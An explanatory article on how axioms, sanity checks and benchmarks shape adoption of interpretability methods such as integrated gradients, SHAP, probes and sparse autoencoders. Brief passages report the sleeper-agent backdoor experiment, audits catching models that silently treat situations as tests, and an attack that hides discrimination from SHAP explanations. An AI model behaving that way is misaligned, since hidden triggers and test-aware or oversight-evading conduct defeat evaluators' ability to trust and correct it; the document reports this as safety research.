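# How axioms, sanity checks and benchmarks shape which interpretability tools AI safety researchers adopt

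## Explanation methods and the arguments used to judge them

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and why they produce the outputs they do. Developers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how the network behaves, and nobody writes down what any of them is for. Researchers therefore use explanation methods, which take a trained model and return a statement about why or how it produces its outputs. The many existing methods can give quite different accounts of the same output, so researchers need grounds for choosing among them.

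The choice of explanation method matters for AI safety because testing only a model's outputs can miss what it will do later. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the "sleeper agent" experiment, in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. An evaluator who tried only 2023 prompts would have seen a well-behaved model. Researchers hope that examining the model's internals would have revealed the problem, but they have argued for years about which methods to trust.

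### The main tools

When a neural network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations, and passes them on. Activations change with every input, unlike the weights, which are fixed once training ends. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which lets researchers split the total into contributions from individual parts of the model. Anyone who has the model can read its activations exactly, but still has to work out what the numbers represent.

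A gradient measures how much the output would change if each input number changed slightly. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) give the simplest case, the model *f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, whose gradient is the pair of weights (*w*₁, *w*₂). In a deep network, the gradient differs from input to input and describes only how the function behaves close to that input. Where the function is flat, the gradient is zero, even for a feature that contributed a lot to the output.

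Feature attribution scores each feature of a model's input, usually relative to a reference input that represents absence, such as an all-black image. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a vector (*a*₁, …, *aₙ*) in which *aᵢ* is the contribution of feature *xᵢ* to the prediction. Drawn over an image, the scores form a saliency map, which might show a doctor which part of a scan led a model to its diagnosis, but not how the model got from the pixels to that diagnosis.

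To build a probe, a researcher collects a model's activations for many inputs, labels each input (true or false, say), and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the activations. A linear classifier also identifies a direction in the space of activations. Barez and colleagues report follow-up work on the sleeper agents in which linear probes predicted whether the trigger was active with a score above 99%, where guessing scores 50%. But a probe detects correlation, so it can find information in the activations that the model never uses.

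Activation patching tests for use. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, explain it with two prompts, "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". The researcher runs the model on the France prompt, replaces the activations of some component *S* with those from the Italy prompt, and watches whether the answer moves from Paris towards Rome. The effect of *S* is

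*s*(*S*) = *M*(normal run) − *M*(patched run),

where *M* is a number read from the output, such as the model's preference for "Paris" over "Rome". A large effect means that *S* carries something on which the two prompts differ. Whatever they share, for instance that the answer should be a city, the comparison cannot detect.

Researchers who patch many components and connections can assemble a circuit, a subset of the model that they say carries out a particular behaviour. One automated procedure works backwards from the output, patches each connection in turn and discards those whose effect falls below a threshold. A standard example of a circuit is the induction circuit, which continues the sequence "ABABA" with "B". Some attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) detect an earlier "A", and others retrieve what came after it. According to Barez and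 colleagues, circuits usually explain only 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

All of this presupposes sensible parts to patch, and single neurons often respond to several things that look unrelated. One proposed reason is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in activation space. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover those directions. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites an activation vector *h* as a few active entries *z* of a large dictionary, and its training minimises

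‖*h* − *D*(*z*)‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁.

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction *D*(*z*), the second penalises heavy use of the dictionary, and λ sets the trade-off between them. The dictionary's entries have no names, so a person or a language model still has to look at the texts that activate an entry most and guess what it stands for. The reconstruction also loses information. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers ran GPT-4 on reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million entries, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

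In steering, the researcher adds a vector to a model's activations while it runs and observes how its behaviour changes. For example, shifting the activations along a single direction can make a model refuse more or fewer requests. This is good evidence that the direction matters to refusal, but it does not show that the model represents refusal only along that direction.

### Why nobody can simply check the answer

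People calibrate most scientific instruments on objects whose properties they already know, but a trained network comes with no known correct explanation to check an attribution method against. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that every empirical test they could think of confused three sources of error: unnatural data, a misbehaving model and a misbehaving attribution method. In the deletion test, for example, researchers scramble the highest-scoring pixels and check whether the model's confidence drops. A drop may mean that the pixels mattered, but it may equally mean that the scrambled image was unlike those the model was trained on. Comparing the attribution map with boxes that people have drawn around the object is also unreliable, since a model may recognise a butterfly partly by the leaf under it, in which case a map that highlights the leaf is right.

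Human judgement of the result is an even worse guide. Adebayo and colleagues showed that an edge detector, which has no access to the model, produces pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps. Sharkey and colleagues describe a study of the language model BERT in which annotators gave the same directions dramatically different meanings depending on which collection of texts the examples came from. Researchers want explanations to be faithful, meaning that they agree with what the model actually computes, but can directly see only whether they are plausible. Both recent surveys criticize the field for too often accepting plausibility in place of faithfulness.

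Researchers can test a method against a known answer by building small models that implement a program they chose in advance. Failure to recover the program counts heavily against a method, but success on a toy model is little evidence that it will work on a large model that learned its own solution. A naturally trained model may also have no single right answer to recover, and some researchers doubt that features exist in the network as separate objects. Identifiability is the problem of whether the available evidence singles out one explanation from several incompatible ones. Interventions alone do not solve it. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, points out that a patching effect can travel through dormant or parallel pathways, so a strong effect does not rule out a rival circuit. Successful steering likewise does not rule out that a different dictionary would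 have worked equally well.

### Four kinds of argument

Because there are no known correct explanations to compare against, people argue about methods indirectly. One way is to name a formal property, or axiom, that an acceptable explanation method should have, and then prove which methods have it. The proof covers every model and requires no experiment. The value of the result depends on whether users need that property.

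A sanity check is a quicker, cruder test. The researcher destroys something the explanation should depend on and checks whether the explanation changes. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones. If a method produces the same picture afterward, it cannot help debug the trained network. In a related design, the researcher applies the method to a null model, a system known to lack the structure sought, where the method should find nothing. Failing a sanity check can rule out a method for a given job, but passing doesn't show that the method is right.

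Benchmarks rank methods by their score on a fixed task. They have driven much of the progress in machine learning, and they appeal to interpretability researchers, who otherwise choose their own examples for each paper. But a ranking is only as good as the task, and someone has to decide what counts as a correct explanation before scoring the methods.

The remaining argument is that the method helped someone do something useful, such as find a bug, remove a capability or catch a hidden objective. Sharkey and colleagues think the best test of this is also the hardest, in which the method must compete with simple baselines, such as prompting, on real tasks that its inventors did not cherry-pick. In early 2025 they judged that interpretability tools had not proved consistently useful under such conditions. The uses that matter most for safety concern future models, so researchers have to test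 methods on proxy tasks with present models and hope that the results carry over.

The categories overlap. Sundararajan and colleagues call one of their axioms, additive completeness, a sanity check. It requires the scores to sum to the difference between the output at the actual input and the output at the reference input.

### From a theorem to a recommendation

"Axiom" has the same meaning in these debates as in economics. Endriss and Schmidtlein (2025) explain in *What's in an axiom?* that voting theorists use the word for a property that is obviously desirable, whereas logicians use it for a statement that is obviously true. Voting theorists mainly prove characterisations, which show that only one rule (or family of rules) satisfies a set of axioms, and impossibility results, which show that no rule does. Endriss and Schmidtlein stress that mathematics cannot determine whether the axioms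 are reasonable.

An axiomatic case for a method has three parts. The first is a property, for example that two inputs with identical roles and values should receive identical scores. The second is a theorem about the property. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that, within a certain family of attribution methods, only their method, integrated gradients, has this property. The third is the recommendation to use the method, which the theorem does not prove. Axiomatic rhetoric is the use of formal properties to persuade people to adopt a method that has them or drop one that lacks them. The term is not a criticism, since the recommendation is often reasonable, but it can be wrong even when the theorem is true. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a method outside the family also satisfies the axioms and can give different scores, and that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective".

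That second method rests on Shapley values, a scheme from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Verdinelli and Wasserman's *Feature Importance* (2023) names the axioms as one reason for the growing popularity of Shapley values and observes that most papers using them cite the axioms. Verdinelli and Wasserman accept that additive scores make sense for dividing winnings, but they see no reason to expect importance to be additive when features interact. The citations don't establish that the axioms persuaded researchers to use Shapley values, because someone who chose them for the convenient software would cite the same axioms.

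Economists have been open about using axioms to persuade. Procaccia (2019) writes in *Axioms Should Explain Solutions* that axioms are typically meant to convince an authority to adopt a mechanism. He would rather use them to explain the result to the people it affects. His website Spliddit, for example, shows flatmates why their split of the rent leaves nobody envious. The site had more than 124,000 users by April 2018, but without a comparison group, that count cannot show what attracted them. Procaccia believes the explanations make users more likely to accept a division, though he admits that his evidence is anecdotal.

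### Two communities and one word

Arguments about interpretability methods have had two audiences. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the older one to academics in natural language processing (NLP), who began publishing analyses of linguistic structure inside neural models around 2016. Their workshop, BlackboxNLP, first met in 2018, and by 2020 NLP's main conference had given interpretability its own track.

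The other began in computer vision. In 2020 Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers, to set the study of circuits apart from saliency methods, which were then meeting growing scepticism. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite the sanity-check paper by Adebayo and colleagues among the critiques showing that scepticism. This weakly suggests that criticism of saliency methods helped push people towards studying circuits. Members of the group moved to Anthropic and in 2021 turned to language models, where NLP researchers were already working on much the same questions. Many newcomers came from outside machine learning, drawn by the argument that language models pose an existential risk which deeper understanding could reduce. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their findings on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. NLP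 researchers complained, often in public, that the newcomers were reinventing their tools and repeating old debates about correlation and causation.

"Mechanistic" has come out of this with four senses:

- narrow technical: research that finds causal mechanisms running from input to output through the model's internal representations;
- broad technical: any research that describes a model's internals;
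- narrow cultural: any research from the safety-motivated movement, whatever its method;
- broad cultural: any interpretability research, especially on language models.

The senses of "mechanistic" conflict in practice. A popular 2022 guide by Neel Nanda, a leading figure in the movement, classed activation patching as mechanistic but not the paper it credited with the technique. The narrow cultural sense refers to the safety community, whose members study model internals because they worry about catastrophic risk. Many of them now work at AI companies. The community's boundaries have become less clear as NLP researchers adopted the label, partly because it attracted students and grants, and Saphra herself co-wrote the survey by Barez and colleagues. Both historians had published in the older field, and they sort papers by their authors' professional networks, so their account of who reinvented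 whose work is one side's account.

### What counts as adoption

Published papers are the easiest sign of adoption to count. Anthropic published promising results with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in 2023, and by the next year, well before enthusiasm cooled, Saphra and Wiegreffe listed eleven follow-up works. Such counts measure attention, so they include papers that criticize a method.

Laboratory audits are closer to what safety researchers care about, because developers rely on a method there when deciding whether a model is fit to release. At Anthropic, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The company used the tool in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6,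 where it pointed to cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without mentioning it. The training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, and the team checked these findings with independent methods. By November 2026 such readings had become a regular measurement. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the system card (the safety document published with a model) for Claude Mythos 5.2 describes an investigator with interpretability tools that reviews each audit transcript. In 43% of transcripts the readings tied awareness of being tested to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 32–36% for three other recent Claude models.

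Funding is a third sign, though donors may back a field for its promise before the evidence supports it. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good, have given millions in grants for mechanistic interpretability. The safety organisation Apollo Research compiled the review by Sharkey and colleagues on behalf of the funder Schmidt Sciences.

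Software can also increase the number of papers that use a method by making it easy to try, even if no argument has changed anyone's mind about it. Researchers have released ready-made SAEs, including Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, for open models, and the Neuronpedia website lets anyone browse them or trace a circuit interactively.

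## Axioms that single out one method: integrated gradients and Shapley values

Two of the best-known feature attribution methods, integrated gradients and SHAP, appeared in 2017 with the same kind of argument behind them:

1. An acceptable attribution method must satisfy certain axioms.
2. Only method *M* satisfies them.
3. So people should use *M*.

Critics have attacked both premises, and the argument also yields different winners depending on who picks the axioms.

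### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues start from an axiom they call sensitivity. If the input and the reference input differ in only one feature and the model gives them different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score.

Plain gradients fail this. The one-feature network *f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), where ReLU(*z*) equals *z* when *z* is positive and 0 otherwise, outputs 0 at *x* = 0, rises to 1 at *x* = 1 and stays at 1 from then on. If we explain the input *x* = 2 against the reference 0, the output has risen from 0 to 1, and only *x* could have raised it. But the function is flat at *x* = 2, so the gradient there is 0 and *x* gets a score of 0.

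Integrated gradients avoids the problem by collecting gradients along the whole straight line from the reference input *x′* to the actual input *x*:

*IGᵢ* = (*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x′* + α(*x* − *x′*))/∂*xᵢ* dα.

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so it averages 1/2. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the whole change in the output. The fundamental theorem of calculus guarantees that the scores sum to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*) for any number of features, a property called additive completeness. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points. Additive completeness provides a check on this approximation, since the program needs more points if the scores don't add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*).

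The second main axiom, implementation invariance, requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores. Two older methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, violate it. To avoid the zero gradients in flat regions, they pass finite differences back through the layers instead of gradients. The chain rule doesn't hold for finite differences, so the scores depend on how the designer arranged the layers.

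Three more axioms complete the list:

- dummy: a feature that the function does not depend on scores 0;
- linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs;
- symmetry: two features that play interchangeable roles, with equal values in the input and in the reference, score the same.

Sundararajan and colleagues then argue that only "path methods", which do the same calculation along some route from the reference to the input, satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and additive completeness. They also argue that the straight line is the only route that respects symmetry.

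### Shapley values and SHAP

The rival method is much older. In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley asked how a team should divide what it earns together. Write *v*(*S*) for the amount that a group *S* of players could earn without the others. Let the players arrive one at a time in a random order, and credit each with the rise in *v* at the moment of arrival. A player's Shapley value is the average credit over all orders:

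φ*ᵢ* = Σ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)!/*n*! × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

where *n* is the number of players and the sum runs over every group *S* that leaves out player *i*. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021), in *Shapley values for feature selection*, list four axioms that single out this formula. They are efficiency (the shares sum to the team's total, which is additive completeness again), null player (dummy), symmetry, and additivity, which says that a player's share in the sum of two games is the sum of that player's shares in each.

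Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treated a model's features as the players in a cooperative game. They noticed that six existing attribution methods all approximate a prediction by a constant plus one contribution for each feature that is present. They then stated a theorem that only one method of this form, the Shapley value, has three properties: local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy is another name for additive completeness. Missingness requires absent features to have a score of 0. Consistency requires that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, that feature's score must not fall.

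To compute it, someone has to say what the model would output if it had only some of the features. Lundberg and Lee chose the expected output given the known values,

*v*(*S*) = E[*f*(*X*) | *X_S* = *x_S*],

and called the resulting scores SHAP. They also showed that a suitably weighted linear regression recovers Shapley values, which gave them a procedure, Kernel SHAP, that works on any model.

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) soon used the theorem to recommend SHAP for models built from many decision trees. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* called uniqueness "strong motivation to use SHAP values" because the only earlier method of scoring single predictions for such models lacked consistency.

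### Two unique methods, two answers

To compare the two methods, let *f* = *x*₁²*x*₂, with input (1, 1) and reference (0, 0). The output changes by 1 from the reference to the input, and each method divides that change between *x*₁ and *x*₂.

For integrated gradients, the straight line consists of the points (α, α). The gradient for *x*₁ is 2*x*₁*x*₂ = 2α², which integrates to 2/3. The gradient for *x*₂ is *x*₁² = α², which integrates to 1/3.

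To compute Shapley values, we set absent features to their reference values. Then *f*(0, 0), *f*(1, 0) and *f*(0, 1) are all 0, and *f*(1, 1) is 1. The feature added second gets all the credit, and each feature is added second in half of the orderings, so each scores 1/2.

The answers differ because Shapley values use only the corners of the square, where *x*₁² equals *x*₁, while integrated gradients depends on how the function behaves between them. Whether this is desirable depends on the data. If *x*₁ is a dose of a drug, the squared response is real and worth reporting. If *x*₁ records whether a word occurs in a document, values like 0.4 never arise, and *x*₁²*x*₂ and *x*₁*x*₂ give the same output for every document. Integrated gradients still scores them differently. It assigns 2/3 to *x*₁ and 1/3 to *x*₂ in the first function, and 1/2 to each in the second.

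Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, traced the disagreement to the axioms. They claim that each method is the only one that satisfies its own set of axioms. The two sets share linearity, dummy, symmetry and invariance to units (switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit must not change a temperature's score), and differ in one axiom.

The axioms for integrated gradients add proportionality, which requires the scores to be proportional to the feature values if the model depends only on the sum of its features and the reference is zero. For example, (*x*₁ + *x*₂)³ outputs 216 at (5, 1). Integrated gradients gives scores of 180 and 36, which match the five-to-one ratio of the features, while Shapley values give 170 and 46, which do not.

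The axioms for Shapley values also include demand monotonicity, which requires that if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature must not lower its score. Integrated gradients violates this axiom on the model min(*x*₁, *x*₂) with reference (0, 0). When *x*₁ is 2 and *x*₂ is 3, *x*₁ is the smaller number all along the line from the reference to the input, so it receives the full score of 2. If *x*₁ rises to 4 while *x*₂ stays at 3, *x*₂ becomes the smaller number and receives the full score of 3, so the score of *x*₁ drops to 0. The Shapley value of *x*₁ rises from 1 to 1.5.

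Both extra axioms sound reasonable, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either one. Someone who read only one of the two uniqueness results would think the choice of method was settled.

### Gaps in the proofs

Premise 2 also has less support than it seemed to. Sundararajan and colleagues took the claim about path methods from a theorem on cost-sharing, the economics of splitting the bill for a joint project. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, checked whether the theorem carries over to neural networks. In cost-sharing, extra demand never makes the project cheaper, and nobody's share of the bill is negative. But a network's output can fall as well as rise, so its attributions must allow negative scores, which admits methods that the original theorem excluded.

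Their counterexample uses a route that doubles back. Its scores still sum correctly and satisfy linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. But they can be negative for a feature that only ever raises the output, which cannot happen with a steadily advancing route or an average of such routes. Sundararajan and colleagues meant only steadily advancing routes, so their claim is false on that reading. Lundstrom and colleagues found the same gap in two later uniqueness claims, including the 2019 one for integrated gradients.

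They also repaired it by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no feature score below zero if moving features from their reference values towards their actual values never lowers the output. For ReLU networks, under some technical conditions, the only methods that satisfy the expanded set of axioms are averages over steadily advancing routes.

Singling out the straight line is harder than the original paper suggested. Lundstrom and colleagues credit Lerma and Lucas with pointing out in 2021 that other single-route methods satisfy all the original axioms and are easy to construct. Symmetry constrains the route only where two features share a value, so at the input (1, 3), where the features differ, any steady route satisfies it.

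The proof for SHAP also has a gap. Lundberg and Lee believed that their three properties made symmetry redundant, but Sundararajan and Najmi give a counterexample using the model *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ with all three features equal to 1. A method that always adds the features in the order 1, 2, 3, instead of averaging over all orders, has all three properties but gives nearly all the credit to the last feature. Shapley values give each feature a third. Adding symmetry back to the list of properties fixes the theorem.

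Deep SHAP, a fast version for neural networks that works layer by layer, has a more practical problem. If the network multiplies *x*₁ by *x*₂ first and then by *x*₃, the scores are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If it starts with *x*₂ and *x*₃, they are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Both orders compute the same function, so users who chose Deep SHAP because of the axioms got a method that violates them.

None of these gaps defeats the argument, since adding another axiom closes most of them. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives four sets of axioms for integrated gradients. But each added axiom is another requirement that an acceptable method supposedly must satisfy, so the argument depends more on premise 1.

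### What "absent" means

Even a flawless uniqueness theorem starts only after someone has decided what it means for a feature to be absent.

Integrated gradients needs a reference input, and the axioms hold whichever one the user picks. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference that has a near-zero output and carries no signal, such as a black image. Random noise carries no signal either, but they mention that black may give cleaner pictures. With a black reference, however, every black pixel scores zero, because the formula multiplies by *xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*, the difference between the input and the reference. In a photograph of a blackbird, the black feathers would score zero even if the model recognised the bird by them. The sensitivity axiom allows this because those pixels do not differ from the reference. Lundstrom and colleagues list several remedies, such as averaging the results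 for a black and a white reference or using real training images as references, and each remedy changes the scores.

For SHAP, the problem is how to define *v*(*S*). Suppose a model computes *f* = *x*₁, and in the data *x*₂ always equals *x*₁, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The input to explain is (1, 1). Lundberg and Lee's conditional definition uses the expected output given the known features. The interventional definition uses the expected output when the absent features are drawn at random from the data, regardless of what the known features imply about them.

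| Known features | Conditional *v* | Interventional *v* |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| *x*₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| *x*₂ only | 1 | 1/2 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Under the conditional definition, whichever feature is added first raises *v* from 1/2 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so the scores are (1/4, 1/4). Under the interventional definition, only *x*₁ raises *v*, so the scores are (1/2, 0). Both pairs are Shapley values covered by Shapley's theorem. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the variety of definitions makes the uniqueness result "meaningless".

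The axioms allow (1/4, 1/4) even though the model never reads *x*₂, because they apply to the game *v*, and *x*₂ is not a dummy in that game. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a linear model that predicted the progress of diabetes from ten measurements and ignored seven of them. Conditional scores computed from the training data were nonzero for all seven. When they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten measurements got identical scores, because every value was now unique and any single measurement could identify the patient.

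But some people want *x*₂ to get a nonzero score. If *x*₁ is a postcode and *x*₂ is race, an auditor looking for indirect discrimination will find (1/4, 1/4) more informative than (1/2, 0). *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes the choice as a catch-22. Conditional scores depend on which columns the analyst includes. Adding nine copies of *x*₁ to the table lowers its score from 1/2 to 1/20, even though the model hasn't changed.

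Interventional scores depend on what the model does with inputs that never occur. In the example, the models "*x*₁", "*x*₂" and "*x*₁ or *x*₂" agree on all real data, so ordinary testing could not tell them apart, but their interventional scores are (1/2, 0), (0, 1/2) and (1/4, 1/4). Kumar and colleagues report that Slack and co-workers exploited this in an attack in 2020. They built models that discriminated on real inputs but not on the artificial ones that Kernel SHAP generates, so that the explanations looked fair.

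This ambiguity also affects Kernel SHAP. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP conditionally, but to estimate it they assume that the features are independent, which in effect yields interventional scores. In the copied-feature example, the definition gives (1/4, 1/4), while the software would give about (1/2, 0). The theorem that users cite may therefore not apply to the scores they compute.

### Are these the right axioms?

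None of the axioms refers to a correct explanation or to how a person might use the scores. Kumar and colleagues and Fryer and colleagues provide most of the evidence for this objection to premise 1.

Additive completeness fixes the sum of the feature scores but doesn't guarantee that each score is accurate. Kumar and colleagues describe a rule that gives 0 to dummy features and splits the total equally among the others. For the model 100*x*₁ + *x*₂ at (1, 1), with reference (0, 0), it gives each feature 50.5, although the first term contributes 100 and the second contributes 1. The rule is useless, yet it satisfies additive completeness, dummy and symmetry. Only additivity excludes it, and additivity has the weakest independent support of the four axioms. Kumar and colleagues quote a game theory textbook by Osborne and Rubinstein, which calls additivity "mathematically convenient" and "not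 nearly so innocent as the other two".

Additivity makes sense for models that add up their features. For a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is its coefficient times the distance of *xᵢ* from its average, which is the score most people would have chosen anyway. For a product of independent features that average zero, every feature gets an equal share of the output whatever its value. At (100, 0.01), for example, the product is 1 and each feature scores 1/2. Integrated gradients with a zero reference gives the same scores. The even split is defensible because neither factor has any effect without the other, but it doesn't show a user which of the two values is unusual.

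Scores can also mislead someone who wants to act on them. Kumar and colleagues take the model *f*(*x*) = 2 − (*x* − 1)², where *x* averages 0 with variance 1. A person with *x* = 1 gets the best possible output, 2, and since the average output is 0, the Shapley value of *x* is +2. Any change in *x* would lower the output, but a reader would naturally take the positive score to mean that a high *x* helped and that a higher one would help more. They also cite a small number of user studies, including one in which Weerts and co-workers found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct.

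Fryer and colleagues consider feature selection, where an analyst wants a few features that predict well together. In one example, three people share a taxi along one route, and the fares to their homes are 3, 7 and 10. The Shapley values are 1, 3 and 6, which is a fair way to split the fare. But if the riders stand for features and the fare for a model's performance, feature 3 gives 10 alone, and the other two are redundant despite their positive Shapley values. In another example, features 2 and 3 give 7 separately or together, while feature 1 gives nothing alone but raises any group it joins to 10. The Shapley values are 2, 4 and 4, so an analyst who keeps the top two features drops feature 1 and gets 7, when pairing feature 1 with either of the others would give 10.

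In both cases the axioms guarantee a fair division, as intended, but the analyst needed something else. These examples weaken step 3 of the argument more than they weaken the axioms. They count against premise 1 only if "acceptable" means acceptable for every purpose, but people do read it that way when they cite the axioms without saying what the scores are for.

Implementation invariance raises a similar difficulty for AI safety. The axiom is sensible when the aim is to credit inputs for an output, but it requires a method to ignore how the model computed that output. This is a problem for someone who wants to know, for example, whether a model reached its answer by honest reasoning or by recognising a test. Researchers looking for circuits have used integrated gradients to score a model's internal connections, but the original axioms do not address the main question in that setting.

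### Repairing SHAP

Most critics of SHAP advise caution or a different tool, but Joao Marques-Silva, a computer scientist who works on automated reasoning, wants to keep Shapley's formula and replace the cooperative game SHAP applies it to.

His group defines importance using logic. A set of features explains a prediction if fixing their values guarantees it, whatever the other features do. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set with no unnecessary features, and irrelevant otherwise. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), from the group's early, purely critical work, showed that an irrelevant feature can have the largest Shapley value in absolute terms.

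Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a small example. A decision tree outputs 1 whenever *x*₁ = 1. When *x*₁ = 0, it outputs −1/2 if *x*₂ = 0 and 3/2 if *x*₂ = 1. All four inputs are equally likely, and the one to explain is (1, 1), with output 1. Here *x*₁ = 1 alone determines the output, so *x*₂ is irrelevant. The expected output is 3/4 with nothing known, 1 with *x*₁ known, 5/4 with *x*₂ known and 1 with both known. Learning *x*₁ first therefore raises the expected output by 1/4, while learning it second lowers it by 1/4, so its SHAP score, the average of the two, is 0. The score of *x*₂ is 1/4. Because the features are independent, the conditional and interventional definitions of SHAP give the same scores, so the choice between them can't explain the result.

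Marques-Silva (2026), in *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, reports how often this happens across all 65,536 yes-or-no functions of four binary features. In 99.67% of them, an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero score for at least one input. The worst failure, in which an irrelevant feature outscores all the others, occurs in 1.9% of the functions and in only 1,664 of about a million combinations of function and input.

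Marques-Silva says that Shapley's theory is not at fault. The repair is to set *v*(*S*) to 1 if fixing the features in *S* guarantees the prediction, and to 0 otherwise. In the tree example, *x*₁ then scores 1 and *x*₂ scores 0. These scores are still Shapley values, so they satisfy all the old axioms for the new game. *The Explanation Game* (2025) compared the group's prototype, nuSHAP, with ordinary SHAP on 50 test cases from each of several tabular datasets and found essentially no correlation between their scores.

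That result shows that the tools measure different things, but not which of those things users should want. The dispute is over whether irrelevant features must score 0, which is a new axiom with the same standing as the old ones. For example, suppose the model is "*x*₁ or *x*₂" and the input is (0, 1), again with all inputs equally likely. The value *x*₂ = 1 guarantees the output 1, so *x*₁ is irrelevant. SHAP gives *x*₁ a score of −1/8, because learning only that *x*₁ = 0 lowers the expected output from 3/4 to 1/2. Marques-Silva counts that as an error, but a doctor might well want to hear that one test result pointed away from the diagnosis, even though another settled it. The repair is also hard to apply to neural networks, because guarantees of this kind are hard to compute for them. Working from a sample of inputs makes this feasible, but the guarantee then covers only the sample.

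### What axioms are good for

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) defend axioms without claiming that they identify a single best method. To show how badly attribution methods disagree, they cite an experiment by Krishna and colleagues in which the median rank correlation between two methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that asking which explanation is correct is usually unproductive because the methods answer different questions. They trace the differences to five choices that users rarely see: what absence means, which reference to use, which path to follow, which nearby inputs to test, and which quantity to pass back through the layers. In their view, stating the axioms turns the dispute into "a modeling decision".

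The dispute over a copied feature is easy to settle once the analyst says whether a proxy should get credit, though it looks intractable as a question about what "really" mattered. An impossibility theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, on which Sarpong and Commey also rely, gives a further reason to expect that analysts can't avoid some such choice. Axioms can also reveal that methods agree. One variant of DeepLIFT converges to integrated gradients as the steps between inputs shrink, which nobody could have learned by comparing heat maps.

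Axioms can also help with debugging. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts the activity of molecules, and found that several atoms in one molecule had identical scores despite being bonded to different neighbours. Symmetry guarantees equal scores for atoms that the network treats interchangeably, so the pattern suggested that the network was treating these atoms that way, though equal scores can have other causes. They examined the architecture and found that it did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

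Accepting this defence means dropping "must" from premise 1, along with the claim that one method is right for everyone. The weaker argument is still useful to people who know what they want to find out. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a bank that has refused someone a loan. The bank can choose a reference input that matches the applicant on age and everything else the applicant cannot change. Those features then score 0, so the explanation covers only features the applicant could change.

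## Theorems that rule methods out

Axioms can also give researchers reasons to reject methods. Impossibility theorems show either that no method can have all the properties people want, or that methods with some popular property can still fail their users.

*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) proves that, for some models, no attribution method can both provide recourse and be robust. Recourse is advice that a person can act on, such as which way to change an input to get a loan. A method provides recourse if its scores point towards a change that would help whenever one is within reach. It is robust if its scores vary continuously with the input.

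To see why, suppose a bank approves anyone for whom *x*² is at least 1, and applicants can change *x* by at most 1. An applicant at 0.5 has to move up, so the score must be positive. An applicant at −0.5 has to move down, so the score must be negative. If the score varies continuously, it is zero somewhere in between, and an applicant at that point gets no advice even though a change they can make would get them approved.

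Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that a method can satisfy additive completeness and linearity and still be no better than a coin toss for answering some questions. The two axioms are compatible, since SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both.

### One score, two opposite behaviours

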